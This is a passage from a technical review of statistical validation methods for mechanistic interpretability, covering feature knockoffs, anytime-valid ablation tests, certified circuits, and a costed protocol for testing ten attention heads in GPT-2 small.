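The knockoff guarantee assumes that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. This study fitted a Gaussian, which is a poor match for features that are usually zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features, for example, fired on only 5% of the sentences. The result also doesn't establish that the other 383 features are noise or spurious correlation, as the paper describes them, because a feature can miss the cutoff when the sample is too small. Finally, knockoffs test whether a feature helps to predict the label given the other features, not whether the network uses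 it.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) tests ablation effects instead. The method runs prompts with and without a feature and accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that the feature is unnecessary. As with confidence sequences, the researcher can stop at any time. The evidence required for each feature depends on how many others pass. If six of 89 candidates pass at a false discovery rate of 5%, each needs an evidence value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297, compared with 20 for a single test. This correction is valid under any dependence between the features.

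On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the method selected six of 89 candidate features, five of which had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data. The two methods test different hypotheses, and the Gaussian assumption may have failed, so this result doesn't show that ablation tests are more sensitive. Ablation tests can also miss both features when two are redundant.

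### Keeping the components that recur

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses which components the search returns rather than how well they score. The method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if the search almost always includes it and rejects it if the search almost always leaves it out. It makes no decision on the rest, which also stay out of the final circuit.

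They prove that each firm decision would be the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

where p is the probability of deletion and τ is the share of runs that have to agree. With their default settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Protecting against ten edits with the same τ would mean deleting about 94% of the examples in every run. With 100 prompts, each search would see about six.

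The guarantee protects against a few odd examples. A fresh sample of 100 prompts differs from the old one in all 100 places, so we can't tell from a radius of 1 whether the search would find the same components again.

In GPT-2 small, certified versions of EAP-IG circuits had 58% fewer connections than the originals on the Mary-and-John task and 75% fewer on the year task, and were still 100% accurate on held-out prompts. However, the researchers tuned the deletion rate and τ for each task and reported the best configuration.

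In an image model, the certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. But the test for each class used only images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%, a difference large enough to make the circuits a poor explanation of what the network does.

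The 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as one search, because the researchers could store each example's results and reuse them. A greedy search would save less, because it can reuse a score only if it has already tried the same set of heads on the same prompt, and different deletions will lead it to different sets. If several heads are interchangeable, the method would also discard all of them, as a majority vote would.

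### A protocol for ten heads out of 144

Suppose a researcher wants to use ten heads, chosen by greedy forward selection, to explain how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task. Before running anything, the researcher writes down the 20 templates the claims will cover, the ablation method, the score and the results that would count as success. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* recommends fixing the thresholds for success before generating the test data. In the paper's worked example on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds set in advance.

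The search uses 1,000 prompts, 50 from each template. If two heads' effects differ by 0.02 and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the search will rank them in the wrong order about 2% of the time. After the search, the researcher keeps the chosen set fixed and switches to new prompts. The table gives the number of ablated runs, excluding the few runs that measure the baselines.

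| Step | New prompts | Runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for ten heads | 1,000 | 1,395,000 | Nothing yet |
| Score the frozen set | 2,400 | 2,400 | The set is sufficient on new prompts |
| Score 199 random sets | Same 2,400 | 477,600 | The set beats others of its size |
| Ablate only the ten heads | Same 2,400 | 2,400 | The network relies on the set |
| Ablate each head alone | Same 2,400 | 24,000 | Every working set needs this head |
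| Repeat a small search with random answers | 100 | 2,790,000 | The search finds more than luck |
| Search nine more times | 30,600 | 12,576,600 | The search returns the same heads |

If the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 2,400 prompts give a confidence interval of ±0.02. Suppose the ten heads scored 0.88 in the search and score 0.81 on these prompts. The researcher reports 0.81, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.83, and mentions the 0.88 only to show the drop. A researcher who wants to monitor the score as results come in needs a confidence sequence, which will require far more prompts if the claim is about a threshold close to the true score.

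A researcher who wants to claim how few heads are enough should freeze the whole sequence of sets from the search, including some larger than ten. The researcher can then use the fresh prompts to test the largest set against the threshold, then the next largest, and so on until one fails. Because the order was fixed in advance, each test can use the full 5% error rate, and the chance of any false claim is still at most 5%.

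The random sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. If three of the 199 random sets score at least 0.81, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(199 + 1), or 0.02.

If the network still scores well with the ten heads ablated, the researcher should say that they are sufficient but not necessary. Testing the heads one at a time gives ten chances of a false positive, so each head's confidence interval should extend 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

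For a rerun null, the researcher runs the search once with the real answers and 19 times with random ones, all on the same 100 prompts. The real search has to score higher than all 19 others for a p-value of 0.05. If compute is short, this is the step to drop, because a set of components chosen from noise would already have scored about zero when tested on prompts not used in the search.

To check stability, the researcher runs nine extra searches, each on 1,000 new prompts, and scores each resulting set of heads on its own 2,400 new prompts. The researcher then reports how often each head appears in the ten sets and the average overlap between pairs of sets. A head that appears in only four of the ten should not be singled out. The average drop in score across the ten searches estimates the selection bias with a standard error of about 0.006. Published studies of greedy component searches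 lack this measurement.

The stability report takes nearly three-quarters of the computing. Someone who only wants to claim that the ten heads are sufficient can stop after the second row. By then they will have used 3,400 prompts and about 1.4 million runs, almost all of them in the search.
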